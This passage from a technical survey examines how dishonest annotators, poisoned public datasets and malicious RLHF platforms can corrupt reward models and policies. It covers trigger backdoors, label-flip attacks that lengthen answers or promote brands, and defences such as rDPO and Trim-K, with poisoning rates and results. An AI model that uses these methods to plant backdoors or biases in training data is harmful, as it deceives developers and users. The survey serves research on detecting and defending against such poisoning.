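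The tactic can go wrong if the other side copies it. If the three supporters of A report A, C, B, A wins with 6 points, but C comes second with 5, even though all five people think C is the worst answer.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. But developers usually compare answers that their current model is likely to write. If C is so bad that the model never writes it, the two raters cannot lie about it.

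Borda count also does not account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although mentioning them would help poorer students far more than it would bother everyone else. Those students have a reason to exaggerate if they can. Better training on the same labels cannot fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

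They suggest having the reward model output a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see disagreement and judge an answer by the bottom of its range. They tried this on HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, using prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The reward model preferred the harmful answer on 13% of these prompts, down from 25%. But the same approach could help a hostile minority, because a few false labels that widen an answer's range would lower its score.

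### How far one labeller can move the result

Labellers can also lie about things they don't care about. In a two-person example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, each answer has two features, such as brevity and warmth. One person values only brevity and the other only warmth. Answer A has ½ of each, and answer B has ¾ brevity and no warmth. A developer maximising the pair's total benefit would choose A, which gives 1 against B's ¾. If the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to ½ and B wins. This raises the first person's benefit from ½ to ¾ and reduces the other's from ½ to nothing. A similar lie works when the developer tries to maximise the benefit of the worst-off labeller, because the liar can pretend to be that person.

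Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single labeller can destroy almost all of the group's benefit. Suppose ten people each value accuracy with a weight of 1, and the developer accepts weights of up to 10. An eleventh person benefits slightly from an inaccurate answer that happens to be full of emoji, though nobody cares about emoji. If this person reports a weight of 10 on emoji, their report counts as much as the other ten combined. The inaccurate answer then wins if its emoji score is slightly higher than the accurate answer's accuracy score.

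A labeller needs no special skill to report such a weight. In the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller with a weight of 1 chooses the answer with one more unit of a feature 73% of the time, and a labeller with a weight of 10 chooses it almost always. The attack depends on the difference between honest weights and the largest weight the developer accepts. A lower limit would reduce the damage, but it would also restrict labellers who honestly have strong preferences.

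### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof rule with $k$ labellers achieves, in some cases, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. Their proof treats answers as candidates in an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if a voting rule can elect at least three different candidates and never gives anyone a reason to lie, it must always elect one particular voter's favourite.

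Suppose this voter's favourite is worthless to everyone else, while their second choice is worth almost as much to them and is everyone else's favourite. With ten labellers, the rule yields a total benefit of 1 when nearly 10 was available. Adding randomness to the rule does not improve the worst case.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative weight. This leaves only two options for each feature, so the theorem, which needs at least three candidates, no longer applies. This is a strong assumption for language, where features tend to change together.

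Their rule fits separate weights for each labeller and takes the median weight for each feature. In the example with formal and casual answers, four of the reported gaps are −0.41 and the fifth is 2.94. The median is −0.41 however much the fifth person exaggerates.

A developer must estimate the weights from a limited number of labels. The rule therefore calculates a margin of error for each person and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. This leaves a small reason to exaggerate, because an estimation error can reverse the sign of a weak preference. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, a labeller can gain at most about $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic term. The factor $\kappa$ is large if the labeller's comparisons barely test some feature that a policy might use. With 1,600 comparisons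 and 3,072 features, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 1.4, so the guarantee is very weak.

The rule's loss in average benefit, again ignoring constants and logarithms, is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the labellers' comparisons cover the best policy. The same limit holds if labellers exaggerate in their true direction. In the second term, doubling the number of labellers means that each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the bound the same.

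The first term covers the difference between the median and the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this difference disappears as more labellers join, which is true if tastes are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If 80 people give a feature a weight of −1 and 20 give it +9, the average is +1 and the median is −1. Recruiting more people in the same proportions changes neither number. The median rule resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people on either side feel, so it would still leave the Pell Grants out.

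The rule also requires a record of who made each label, and someone with several accounts gets several votes. Removing the incentive to lie does not make a hostile labeller harmless, because someone who wants a chatbot to write insecure code can report that preference truthfully. The median limits the influence of hostile labellers only while they are in the minority.

### Corrections for random mistakes

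When the developer has only pooled labels, one option is to treat false labels as accidents. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is wrong with the same known probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Their method, rDPO, replaces the usual loss $\mathcal{L}$ with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as recorded})-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

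The new loss, averaged over the possible random errors, equals the loss on the correct labels. If mistakes reverse a random 30% of the labels from the 100 raters, the expected vote for A drops from 80 to 62. The new loss acts as if the vote were $(62-30)/0.4=80$.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, and the theory suggests that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO would need with clean labels. At an error rate of 30%, that is 6.25 times as much. Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels at random. rDPO scored 0.99, the same as training on honest labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88.

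An attacker chooses which labels to flip, so the errors do not average out in this way. Suppose that 30% of the labels in a large dataset are false, but the attacker has flipped 40 of A's 80 votes on this pair. The dataset then contains 40 votes for A, which rDPO treats as $(40-30)/0.4=25$. The correction increases the false majority against A from 60 votes to 75. On a similar pair that the attacker left alone, it turns 80 honest votes for A into 125 out of 100. No reward gap can produce a share above 100%, so training keeps widening the gap.

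The same thing happens in the gradient, where rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight DPO gives each label, whether true or false. Flipping a label therefore changes the gradient $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times as much as it would under DPO, or 2.5 times as much when $\varepsilon=0.3$. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but they rely on the correct labels to outweigh this on average.

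*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces another method, Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that the policy fits badly. This reduces the effect of isolated mistakes, which usually contradict what the policy has learned from other pairs. Coordinated flips, however, are consistent with one another, and once the policy has learned them, Dr. DPO gives less weight to the honest labels that contradict them.

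### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence that does not try to identify false labels. It relies on the proof in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient of log-linear DPO by a fixed vector, $\beta v$. The length of this vector, $s=\beta\|v\|$, is the pair's impact score. Flipping the label does not change the score, so a developer can calculate it from poisoned data.

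Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. The developer chooses $K$, and the guarantee holds only if the attacker has flipped no more than $K$ labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps the high-scoring pairs but gives them less weight. The pair with the $j$-th highest score gets a weight of $\exp(-(K+1-j)/T)$ if $j\le K$, and every other pair keeps a weight of 1. Soft-Trim-K approaches Trim-K as $T$ shrinks and DPO as $T$ grows.

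The earlier one-feature example, where the attacker needed a total shift of $10\beta$, shows the effect of trimming. Suppose the answers differ by 1 on the feature in 10 pairs and by 0.1 in another 100, and every honest label favours the answer with more of the feature. The attacker wants training to leave the policy at its starting point, where it gives every label a probability of one half. The honest labels therefore pull with a strength of $\tfrac12(10\times1+100\times0.1)\beta=10\beta$ there. Flipping the labels on the 10 pairs that differ by 1 cancels this pull exactly.

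Trim-K with $K=10$ removes those 10 pairs, and with them half of the honest pull. Each flip among the remaining pairs shifts the gradient by only $0.1\beta$, so the attacker needs 50 flips to cancel the remaining $5\beta$, compared with 100 if the honest pull were still intact.

But trimming also removes the most informative labels. Near the starting policy, the information a pair gives about the feature's weight is proportional to the squared difference between its answers. These squares add up to 10 for the wide pairs and 1 for the narrow ones, so trimming removes 9% of the pairs but 91% of the information about the weight.

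Yang and colleagues derive a bound that separates this cost from the damage the attacker can still do. Let $F$ be the DPO loss on all $N$ honest pairs and $\tilde F$ the loss that Trim-K minimises on the poisoned data. Number the impact scores from highest to lowest, so that $s_{K+1}$ is the highest score left after trimming. For any attack with at most $K$ flips,

$$\|\nabla\tilde F-\nabla F\|\ \le\ \underbrace{B}_{\text{defence's own bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}},\qquad B\le\frac{K s_{K+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j}{N}$$

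The bias $B$ is the largest change that trimming would make to the gradient if every label were honest. In the one-feature example, this change is $0.041\beta$ at the starting policy, and 10 flips that trimming doesn't remove can add $0.010\beta$. Without trimming, 10 flips could change the gradient by $0.091\beta$.

However, a developer who does not know which labels are honest cannot calculate the true bias and must use its upper limit. In the example, that limit is $0.10\beta$, so the guarantee becomes $0.11\beta$, which is worse than the $0.091\beta$ without a defence. The same happens with every dataset, because the upper limit includes $\sum_{j\le K}s_j/N$, the largest effect that $K$ flips could have on ordinary DPO. Trimming can still help, but the developer cannot prove that it does with this version of the bound.

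Yang and colleagues calculate a limit on how far the policy itself can move by dividing the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly training pulls the parameters back when they drift. Trimming informative pairs can reduce the curvature and weaken this limit. They therefore also tested versions with a regularisation penalty, which increases the curvature but adds its own bias.

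### Tests against random and chosen flips

Yang and colleagues first tested the methods on 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with frozen features from a small text model. They flipped 30% of the labels, a deliberately severe rate, using three different attacks. The first flipped labels at random, the second flipped the pairs with the highest impact scores, and the third used the greedy search from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* to push the policy in the opposite direction from honest training. The table shows each resulting policy's KL distance from a policy trained with DPO on honest labels, so lower is better.

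| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
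| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where it moved the policy almost four times as far as undefended DPO did. It received the correct error rate in every test, so a wrong estimate of $\varepsilon$ does not explain the failure.

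Trim-K worked well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes from the lost information, and Trim-K moved the policy just as far when it removed the same number of pairs from clean data. Soft-Trim-K moved the policy by only 0.007 in the same clean-data test. The zeros in the "No attack" column apply to a developer who knows there are no false labels and sets $K$ to zero.

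The targeted attack also chose pairs by the direction of their shifts, and Trim-K removed only 42% of the pairs it had flipped. Trimming therefore reduced the share of false labels only from 30% to about 25%, while deleting nearly 28,000 honestly labelled pairs. The resulting policy was further from the honest one than it would have been without trimming.

Most of the improvement against the targeted attack came from the penalty. Adding it to DPO reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it further to 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO, which other researchers designed for changes in the mix of users, did slightly better, but they moved the policy nearly as far without any attack.

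In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues ran the targeted attack on three datasets, using 6,000 training pairs from each. The distances in this table cover only the two answers in each test pair, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty | Soft-Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
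| Stanford | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

With 5% of the labels flipped, the penalised defences moved the policy at least twice as far as the attack moved undefended DPO. The defences helped on all three datasets only when the attacker controlled 20% or more of the labels. The small attacks were weak because their flips produced only about 30% of the required gradient shift. An attacker with a less ambitious target might do more damage with the same 5%.

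A developer would also have to guess $K$. When the attacker had flipped 20% of the labels, every value of $K$ above zero made Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K worse than ordinary DPO on average, unless they included the penalty. With the penalty, Trim-K did best at the largest value tested, 32% of the data.

Yang and colleagues chose every set of flips without taking the defence into account. An attacker who knows the developer's $K$ could flip only pairs that trimming will keep. The bound covers such an attacker, but the experiments did not test one.

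The bound also requires fixed features. Yang and colleagues tested a network that learns its own features, recalculating the impact scores every 500 steps. The network was tiny, with eight hidden units on top of frozen text features, and the attacker flipped 30% of the labels. Recalculation reduced the distance for Trim-K with the penalty from 0.115 to 0.106. The distance was 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.213 for ordinary DPO. Without the penalty, Trim-K still did worse than ordinary DPO.

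## Experiments: dishonest annotators and poisoned datasets

The linear theory predicts that installing a backdoor takes few poisoned pairs, because honest pairs almost never contain its trigger. Most of the experiments that tested this on real networks date from 2023 and 2024 and used small models far behind current systems. Their exact percentages will not carry over to a modern chatbot, but the reasons an attack worked or failed may still apply.

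### Reversing a reward model

Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who writes a harmful request, adds a secret trigger at the end and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public data, about 42,500 conversations, and in a random subset they added the trigger to the prompts and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, based on LLaMA-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

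They used about 2,200 test pairs to measure how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher, with and without the trigger in the prompt.

| Conversations poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
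| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two sizes, poisoning 0.5% of the data (only 212 conversations) cut the reward model's accuracy when the trigger was present from about 75% to 44%. One passage of the paper misprints the poisoning rate as 0.05%. Accuracy without the trigger barely changed, so a developer who tests the reward model on ordinary held-out pairs would see nothing wrong.

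If the trigger made a reward model reverse every judgement, its accuracy on triggered inputs would be 100% minus its normal accuracy, or about 27% for the smaller model. Poisoning 5% of the data already brought that model down to 28.2%, which explains why doubling the poisoned share to 10% had little further effect. With 0.5% poisoned, the reversal was far from complete.

It made little difference which conversations the attacker poisoned. Picking the most harmful ones worked slightly worse than a random choice at a 0.5% poisoning rate and better at 3%, and Rando and Tramèr judged the two strategies about equal. Six other triggers, one only a single token long, also worked. These results fit the linear theory because every poisoned conversation contains the trigger, so they all act on the same feature.

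A developer may detect a fixed trigger by searching the data for a strange string that keeps recurring. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used anger as the trigger instead. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences, selected representative ones by clustering, attached them to violent requests and flipped the labels. After DPO training, the backdoor also responded to angry sentences that were not in the training data, and it did so more reliably than backdoors built on fixed triggers. But honest users also get angry, so some of their labels may counteract this kind of backdoor.

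### Why the policy resists

A reversed reward model does harm only once a policy learns from it. Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train policies of the same two sizes on the scores of poisoned reward models. They then collected the policies' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them with a reward model trained on clean data. Both policies showed the backdoor only when 5% of the conversations were poisoned, which is about 2,100 conversations and ten times as many as it took to push the reward model's accuracy below one half.

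They think this rate may be impractical for a real attacker. Whether it is depends on how many people do the labelling. In a team of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, two people working at the average pace produce 5% of the data.

One reason for the resistance is that the attacker has less control at this stage, because PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy happens to produce one. The formula for the optimal policy shows how much this matters. Suppose a harmful answer has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and $\tau=0.5$. To make it as likely as all the other answers together, the reward model must score it higher than them by

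$$0.5\times\ln 999\approx 3.45$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that wide means the harmful answer would win 97% of comparisons. A reward model that the attacker has only half reversed will rarely produce such a gap.

The policy also rarely encounters the trigger during PPO. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts for PPO, as Anthropic had done, so the poisoning rate also sets the share of PPO prompts that contain the trigger. At 0.5%, that is one prompt in 200. The policy learns to be harmless from the other 199, and it may respond harmlessly to the triggered one too. If the developer used fresh prompts, the trigger would probably never appear during PPO.

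Longer PPO training helps the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 3%, one pass over the data was not enough to install the backdoor, but two passes were. The backdoor was still weaker than after a single pass at 5%, even though the policy had been trained on slightly more triggered prompts. How thoroughly the attacker has reversed the reward model therefore matters as well.

Attacks on a single topic also require less poisoned data. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, a 3% poisoning rate was enough, but the backdoor had limited effect on other harmful topics. Training for helpfulness alongside harmlessness made no difference. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may tolerate small amounts of poisoned data because it must already handle frequent disagreement between honest annotators.

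The reward model also helps the attacker, because it generalises from false preferences just as it does from honest ones. When Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned data only for supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor did not extend to unseen prompts and topics, even at a poisoning rate of 10%, but it did after PPO.

### Poisoning two stages together

The 5% figure comes from policies that had already been trained on harmful answers to triggered prompts before PPO began, because Rando and Tramèr had also left the poisoned conversations in the supervised fine-tuning data. They report that the attack works even if the fine-tuning data are clean.

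A newer experiment suggests this may not hold in general. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the two stages separately and then together. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and took their preference pairs from the same Anthropic data.

Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs while keeping the fine-tuning data clean produced no meaningful attack success in the smallest Qwen3 model. Replacing 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in the fine-tuning set made the models comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests, but PPO with a clean reward model then reduced that figure to nearly zero. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages, the backdoor remained after PPO.

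These results support the explanation that a policy has to produce harmful answers before PPO can reinforce them. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the policy produce such answers when the trigger appears, and the reward model then determines whether PPO strengthens or removes this behavior. A developer who assesses each dataset separately could conclude that both attacks are harmless.

The two studies differ in other ways that might explain the conflict. Sanderson and colleagues used newer models and trained them explicitly to refuse. They also counted harmful answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr looked for a drop in reward. Both results are for PPO; DPO is compromised at a lower poisoning rate.

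### Choosing which labels to flip

An annotator who controls only the labels cannot add a trigger. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that such an annotator could use to make a model's answers longer. Commercial services usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word, so longer answers cost more. The *RLHFPoison* experiment used LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023, and the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs of answers. Kusaka and colleagues later tried to carry out the attack with fewer flipped labels.

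Their method, RankPoison, starts with the pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, since flipping any of these favours length. It keeps those whose answers a clean reward model scores similarly, so that flipping them does little damage to safety. It then flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset. In terms of the linear theory, it searches for flips that have a large effect on length and a small effect on everything else.

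For comparison, Wang and colleagues flipped the same number of labels in randomly chosen pairs where the shorter answer had won. The table shows the policies after PPO.

| Labels flipped | Average length in tokens | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | – | 7.41% |
| 5%, random choice | 73.5 | 57.09% | 13.65% |
| 5%, RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.10% | 9.90% |
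| 5%, RankPoison without the safety step | 116.1 | 82.41% | 16.67% |

RankPoison added about twice as many tokens to the answers as random flipping did, and it damaged safety less. Without its safety step, the answers became much longer still, but the share of harmful answers more than doubled, which routine testing might reveal. When only 1% of the labels were flipped, RankPoison did not outperform random flipping.

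The reward model changed less than the policy did. In the test pairs, the clean reward model scored the longer answer higher 41.5% of the time, and the poisoned one did so 50.2% of the time. The attack removed a preference for short answers without creating a clear preference for long ones, but the policy's answers still grew by 36%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to build a backdoor by only flipping labels. Under the linear theory, this is impossible if no existing pair contains the trigger, so they chose a common word that already opened many of the questions. Answers to those questions became 24% longer, but the attack also affected the other questions, where answers grew by 14% and the share that were harmful rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

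The method also works on features other than length. Flipping 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks raised the share of answers containing them from 1.7% to 76.3%. In every case, the attacker could see the whole dataset. The main version also needed a reward model trained on honest labels, although a public classifier of harmful text worked just as well.

### Promoting or burying a single answer

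In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants the reward model to rank one particular item above or below the rest. The item could be a chatbot's answer, a product review or a robot's movement.

The simplest way to promote a target item is to flip the pairs in which the losing item most resembles it. To demote an item, the attacker flips pairs whose winner resembles it. On the smaller tasks, Wu and colleagues also tried a more compute-intensive method that estimates how each flip would change the trained reward model. To make the test hard, they promoted the item that a clean reward model ranked lowest. An attack succeeds if the target outscores the other items, and the table gives the best result for each task.

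| Task | Labels flipped | Success in promoting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural reward model | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker, two other simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |
| Three Atari video games | 5% | nearly 50% |

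The 0.3% result is the most striking but the least general. The dataset had 30,000 pairs, so about 90 flips were enough. Wu and colleagues explain that these pairs draw on a limited set of prompts and answers, and many of the answers are identical. An attacker can therefore reverse much of the evidence about a target answer by flipping the small fraction of pairs that contain copies of it. This would not work in a dataset where every answer appeared only once. Wu and colleagues also ran this test only once, because of its cost, but repeated all the others five times.

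Recordings of a robot's random movements are much less likely to repeat, which may be one reason the attack was weaker there. Success also depended on the attack's aim. Attempts to demote the Hopper robot's best movement succeeded almost every time with only 1% of the labels flipped.

The theory suggested that a lone annotator was unlikely to find an efficient set of flips without seeing everyone else's labels. Prospects are better for an attacker with a single target, whose success declined fairly slowly as they knew less of the robot and Atari datasets. Searching for items that resemble the target also requires no knowledge of the reward model, and on several tasks it worked at least as well as the more demanding method.

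Wu and colleagues then ran full RLHF on the chatbot data, this time with a randomly chosen answer as the target. Without an attack, the policy chose that answer less than 1% of the time. With 1% of the labels flipped, it chose it 93% of the time, and with 5% flipped, 99%. The policy was far easier to manipulate here than in the experiments with triggers, probably because favouring one known answer is easier to learn than giving harmful answers to every request.

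### Injecting praise and criticism

Many developers download preference data from public collections, where contributors can add new pairs. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to make a model mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably. They tried 24 attacks, combining six targets (Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, Antifa and refugees) with two datasets and both tones.

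PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, rewrote good existing answers to mention the name in the desired tone. When the aim was praise, at least half of the injected pairs ranked a favourable mention above an answer that honest annotators had rejected. The rest trained the reward model to score an unfavourable mention below both a favourable one and a rejected answer with no mention.

The attack added 3,500 pairs to the 349,000 in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (1%) and 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). Baumgärtner and colleagues then tested whether a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the attacker's answers higher than those honest annotators had liked best.

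| Dataset and tone | Clean reward model prefers the attacker's answer | Poisoned reward model prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, praise | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, criticism | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Stanford, praise | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Stanford, criticism | 67.4% | 88.5% |

The poisoned reward models were never trained on this comparison, because both kinds of answer appeared only as winners in the training data. Their accuracy on honest pairs stayed at about 72%. The effect is much larger on HH-RLHF than on the Stanford data, where even a clean reward model preferred the attacker's answers about 65% of the time. The Stanford answers are Reddit comments, and the rewritten versions may have been more polished.

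Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter policy by fine-tuning it on the winning answers from best-of-N sampling, with N set to 32. They did this three times.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can amplify a bias. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers to any prompt mention Coca-Cola. The chance that a batch of 32 contains at least one mention is

$$1-0.99^{32}\approx 28\%$$

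If the reward model always prefers responses with the mention and the policy learns to copy the preferred responses exactly, one round raises the mention's frequency from 1% to 28%, and the next raises it to almost 100%. Real reward models are less consistent, but in most of the experiments a single round at least doubled the frequency.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the frequency kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By that measure, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Praise worked best. For all six names on HH-RLHF and four of the six on the Stanford data, the model praised the name in at least 95% of its answers. Criticism stayed far below that rate, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of answers.

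An attack this strong would be easy to notice, because the model mentions Coca-Cola in reply to unrelated questions. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that a careful attacker would limit the mentions to suitable prompts, but they did not test this.

As in the PPO experiments, success depended on what the policy was already likely to write. The researchers had also added the attacker's answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, where these answers made up 5.1% of the Stanford examples and 2.3% of the HH-RLHF examples. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model mentioned the name in the desired tone more than 5.3% of the time. With one exception, attacks failed when the reward model preferred the attacker's answers less than 82.8% of the time. The thresholds come from comparing the 24 attacks, in which the researchers did not vary the two factors independently.

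The researchers approximated an attack on the fine-tuning data alone by having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policies' answers. It rarely chose an answer containing a mention unless most of the 32 answers contained one, so they recommend taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

### A platform that changes its customers' labels

Companies that lack the expertise to run RLHF themselves can use ready-made software or send their data to a service. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies a malicious platform of this kind. The platform uses a classifier to check whether a customer's preference pairs concern a topic the attacker is targeting. If they do, it flips labels on that topic before training. It leaves other customers' labels unchanged, which helps it keep a good reputation.

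In the experiment, a customer wants to reduce hate speech and uploads 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF. The classifier marks a quarter of them as containing hate speech. The platform then flips 25% to 100% of the marked pairs, or 6% to 25% of all the data.

| Marked pairs flipped | Accuracy, DistilBERT reward model | Accuracy, GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
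| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

The test covers all topics, so these small drops could reflect larger ones on hate speech. If a quarter of the test pairs also involve hate speech, a DistilBERT model that judged all of those backwards and the rest as before would score about 58%, close to its actual 59.1%. GPT-2 lost only about three points, so it seems to have learned much less of the false preference.

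Entezami and Naseh's second piece of evidence is weaker. The poisoned reward models gave higher scores to a collection of texts related to hate speech than the clean models did, and the researchers infer that the poisoned models encourage such texts. But only differences between scores from the same model are meaningful, so one model can score every text higher than another does without encouraging any of them more.

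The test of the finished policies avoids this problem because a single clean reward model scored all of them. The policies were three versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with 117 to 762 million parameters. Training on poisoned reward models generally lowered their scores, and flipping just a quarter of the marked pairs caused a noticeable shift. But the pattern was uneven. The largest policy, when trained on fully poisoned labels, wrote poor answers that scored close to zero, which looks more like general damage than a targeted change.

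Someone who controls the platform has no need to limit the number of false labels, so this experiment is little help in estimating how many an attack requires. Its main contribution is the scenario, in which every annotator is honest and the customer's own copy of the data is correct.

### Simulated attackers, borrowed data and automatic graders

Nobody in these experiments had to label thousands of pairs dishonestly while a supervisor watched, and Rando and Tramèr assumed that no one checked the labels, so a real attack could be harder. But a real annotator could also write prompts to suit the model in training, whereas Rando and Tramèr were limited to prompts and answers that Anthropic had already collected. The true threshold could therefore be higher or lower than 5%.

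Reusing public data also means the answers came from models other than the one being trained. In online RLHF, honest annotators would see the policy's latest answers and could mark down any bad behaviour it had learned. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their attack might work differently there.

The poisoning rates are hard to compare because they are percentages of different things. The 5% in Rando and Tramèr's experiment is a share of the harmlessness data, equivalent to about 1.3% of all of HH-RLHF. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of refusals, which is less than 0.4% of their fine-tuning examples.

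The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr found the same threshold at 7 and 13 billion, but results from such a narrow range are weak evidence about models many times larger.

The grading is a further source of doubt, because most of the studies used one model to judge another. The clean reward model that Rando and Tramèr used as a grader matches human labels on only about 73% of test pairs. According to its scores, the poisoned policies remained as harmless as before when the trigger was absent. Yet in the published samples, the policies trained with 10% poisoned data often answer such prompts with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but would be obvious to any user. The unpoisoned policies were not much better, replying "Sorry, what?" to several prompts.

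Automatic graders can also give conflicting results. In the RankPoison experiment, a clean reward model rated the attacked policy's answers slightly above those of the unattacked one, while a separate classifier classed a third more of them as harmful. Baumgärtner and colleagues used PaLM 2 both to write the attacker's answers and to judge the tone of the results. They checked 480 of its judgements by hand and found that 90.2% were correct. Sanderson and colleagues inspected their models' answers themselves to decide which were harmful.

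## Experiments: how the training method changes the attack

PPO resists small amounts of poisoned data partly because false preferences must first change the reward model, which then affects the policy only through the answers it samples. DPO skips both steps and trains the policy directly on the preferences. Training with verifiable rewards needs no human preferences. If the reward model or the labels were the source of the weakness, one of these methods should be safer than PPO.

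### Choosing which pairs to poison

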